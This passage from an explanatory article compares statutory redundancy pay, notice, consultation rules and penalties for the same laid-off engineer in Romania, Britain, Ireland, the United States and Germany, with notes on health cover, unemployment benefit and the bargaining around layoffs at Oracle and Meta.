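Romanian law does not guarantee severance pay for redundancy. Chambers' *Employment 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, states that employees are entitled to at least 20 working days' notice and that employers cannot replace this notice with a payment. The engineer's legal minimum is therefore four weeks' salary, or £6,923, which is less than half the British figure.

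Oracle's Romanian staff appear to have done much better than this. The June round of about 526 dismissals followed 404 announced in December 2025. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) cited reports of two months' paid leave before the job ended and severance of up to 12 months' salary, depending on service. That maximum is twice the 26-week ceiling Oracle set in the United States. It probably applied only to people with many years' service, but it still shows that a country's statutory minimum can be a poor guide to what a company will pay.

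In Romania, an employer with at least 300 staff must consult staff representatives if it plans 30 or more redundancies. Smaller companies have lower thresholds. According to Eurofound's *Romania* (2015), an entry in a database of employment law, the representatives then have ten days to propose alternatives, and the employer has five days to answer in writing. If the employer skips this process, the dismissals are void.

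If a dismissal is unlawful, the court cancels it and orders the employer to pay all the wages the employee has missed, according to Eurofound's entry on unlawful dismissal. If the employee asks for the job back, the court must agree without considering whether this is practical. If the company has hired a replacement, that person's contract ends automatically. Both database entries date from 2015, but Chambers described the same basic remedies of back pay and reinstatement in September 2026.

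If the engineer's case took two years, the back pay would be £180,000, four times the maximum British protective award. An employer facing that risk has good reason to offer several months' pay for a mutual separation, which is the option Romanian employers use most, according to Chambers.

### The engineer in four countries

The table applies each country's legal minimum to the same engineer, who has six years' service, earns the equivalent of £90,000 a year and is laid off in a round of layoffs large enough to require collective consultation or WARN Act notice. For Britain, it assumes at least 100 redundancies at one site. The last row illustrates a voluntary offer by applying Meta's US formula to a British salary; it is not what Meta offered in the UK.

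| | Redundancy pay | Minimum notice | Consultation | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | £4,506 | Six weeks (£10,385) | Must start at least 45 days before the first job ends | Up to 180 days' pay (£44,505) |
| Ireland | €7,800 (about £6,783) | Four weeks (£6,923) | At least 30 days before anyone gets notice | Up to four weeks' pay per breach (£6,923), and possible fines |
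| Romania | None | 20 working days (£6,923) | Ten days for staff proposals, five for the employer's reply | Dismissal void, with back pay and reinstatement on request |
| United States (federal law) | None | 60 days (£14,835) | None | Up to 60 days' pay (£14,835) and benefits |
| *Illustration: Meta's US formula* | *28 weeks (about £48,500), including notice pay* | *Included* | *Not part of the formula* | *Not part of the formula* |

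Using the same salary for every country makes the rules easier to compare, but £90,000 is a far more unusual salary in Bucharest than in London or Seattle. The countries would also rank differently for someone on a lower salary. The customer support worker on £600 a week would get £3,600 in statutory redundancy pay in Britain and £6,783 in Ireland, and the shorter Irish notice period would not offset the difference.

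The table also excludes the salary people earn during consultation. If British talks last four weeks and six weeks' notice follows, the engineer receives £21,814 between the start of the talks and the end of the job, including redundancy pay. An Irish engineer with 30 days of talks and four weeks' notice receives about £21,123. An American with 60 days' notice and no severance receives £14,835 between the start of notice and the end of the job, so the British and American legal entitlements are no longer nearly equal once pay during consultation is included.

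### Health insurance and unemployment benefit

Many Americans lose their health insurance along with their job. Private cover for a laid-off software engineer costs about $625 a month, on top of $13,750 in lost salary, according to an analysis reported by The American Bazaar. At that price, Etsy's 12 months of support could be worth $7,500 and Meta's 18 months $11,250. The American Bazaar noted that Meta's cover includes families, so it is probably worth more than that to many people.

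A British employee who loses a job can still use the National Health Service. The health cover in an American severance package mostly replaces access that British workers keep anyway, so counting its full value would overstate how much the package is worth compared with a British one.

Unemployment benefit can matter more than the difference in redundancy pay. In Britain, new-style Jobseeker's Allowance pays less than £100 a week for up to six months, so the engineer would get at most about £2,600. In March 2025, Ireland introduced a more generous benefit for people with at least five years of social insurance contributions. It pays 60% of previous earnings, up to €450 a week, for the first three months, then lower rates for another six months. An engineer out of work for the full nine months would get up to €14,625, or about £12,717. That is almost three times the British statutory redundancy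 payment, which is only £1,185 more than the Irish one.

Unemployment benefits in the United States vary by state. California pays at most $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, which would replace only a small part of an engineer's salary.

### Job security and bargaining

Employees in some countries are harder to dismiss. When Meta cut about 3,600 jobs worldwide in February 2025, Eurofound recorded reports that staff in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands were exempt from immediate redundancy. Staff in the United States and Ireland had already heard about the plans.

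In Germany, an employer choosing between people in similar jobs must consider their length of service, age, dependants and any disability. It must also consult the works council (the elected staff body), where there is one, before each dismissal. German law gives no general right to severance, but it sets out a standard offer of half a month's pay per year of service for an employee who agrees not to sue. For the engineer, that would be £22,500. The employer doesn't have to make this offer, but an employee with a good case can often negotiate at least as much.

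UK entitlements are somewhere between those of Germany and the United States. In September, IBTimes UK's *UK Companies Face New Limits on Layoffs* (2026) described the coming changes to unfair dismissal rules as tougher protection for workers. The word "limits" in the title is a little strong, because British employers will still be able to make any genuine redundancy if they follow a fair process.

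Minimum payments don't show what staff may gain by bargaining during consultation. Irish talks, like British ones, should cover ways to soften the effects of redundancies, according to a statement to the Oireachtas (2023) after Meta's earlier cuts, and better pay is an obvious way to do that. KPMG improved its UK terms this year after consulting staff. Oracle's laid-off workers could ask for more only after the company had told them to stop work, and they won no improvement. The comparison isn't conclusive, since KPMG might have been more generous anyway.

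Representatives have some leverage even when the employer has already decided, because it must keep paying wages while the talks continue. For 120 people on the engineer's salary, that is about £208,000 a week. An employer that wants to give notice sooner may be willing to pay more for an early agreement.
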